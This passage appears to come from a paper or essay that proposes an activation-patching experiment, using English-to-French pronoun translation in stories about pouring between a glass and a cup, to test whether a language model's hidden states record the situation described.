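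- The glass is full and the cup is empty. Anna pours the contents of one into the other. Now it is empty.
- The cup is full and the glass is empty. Anna pours the contents of one into the other. Now it is empty.

In the first text, the glass ends up empty, so the last sentence should be *Maintenant, il est vide*, because *verre* is masculine. In the second, the cup ends up empty, so the pronoun should be *elle*, because *tasse* is feminine. Both texts contain the same words, so an average of static vectors can't distinguish them. The simplest shortcut is to pick the object described as empty, but this gives the wrong answer both times.

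The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Ask a left-to-right model to translate only the last sentence, so that no French version of the first sentence can help it. Check that it gets both texts right.
2. Run the second text and save the hidden states for the sentence about pouring.
3. Run the first text, and replace the states for that sentence with the saved ones from a middle layer onwards.
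4. See whether *il* becomes *elle*.
5. Repeat the experiment with "Now it is full" as the last sentence.

Step 2 uses the pouring sentence because, in a left-to-right model, the states for that sentence can't already contain what the pronoun refers to, since the pronoun comes later. The last step is meant to detect an edit that merely favours feminine words or the concept of a cup, which would produce *elle* whatever the last sentence was. An edit to the situation should change the two pronouns in opposite directions.

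| Text | Inserted states | "Now it is empty" | "Now it is full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass full at first | None | *il* | *elle* |
| Cup full at first | None | *elle* | *il* |
| Glass full at first | From the other text, if they record the situation | *elle* | *il* |
| Glass full at first | From the other text, if they only favour the cup | *elle* | *elle* |

If the results matched the third row across many objects and wordings, the contextual-meaning account would be hard to defend. Its supporters could still say that the inserted states record only what "one" refers to, which is a word's meaning in its context. Researchers could answer this objection with a longer story in which Anna pours the water back and forth several times, because the model could then work out what the last "one" refers to only by tracking which container is full.

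A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because the model might work out the situation afresh at the pronoun from the first sentence, which the edit leaves unchanged. Researchers could test this by blocking attention heads at later positions from drawing on that sentence. If the model still translated correctly, it would have to be using a record stored somewhere between that sentence and the pronoun. The same design works for word senses, with a story that establishes whether the company or the woman was rich before she "left" it.

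Existing experiments each cover part of the full test. Li, Nye and Andreas changed the situation a model represented while keeping the words the same, but their models wrote English instructions rather than translations. Körner and colleagues changed the sense of *avocat* during translation, but they did it by inserting a concept rather than by changing the situation. Emelin and Sennrich erased the decisive word, which tests whether a network uses that word, not whether it uses the situation. Their networks also guessed the pronouns, so there was no correct behaviour to trace. The full test needs a model that already translates such texts reliably and whose hidden states researchers can edit.
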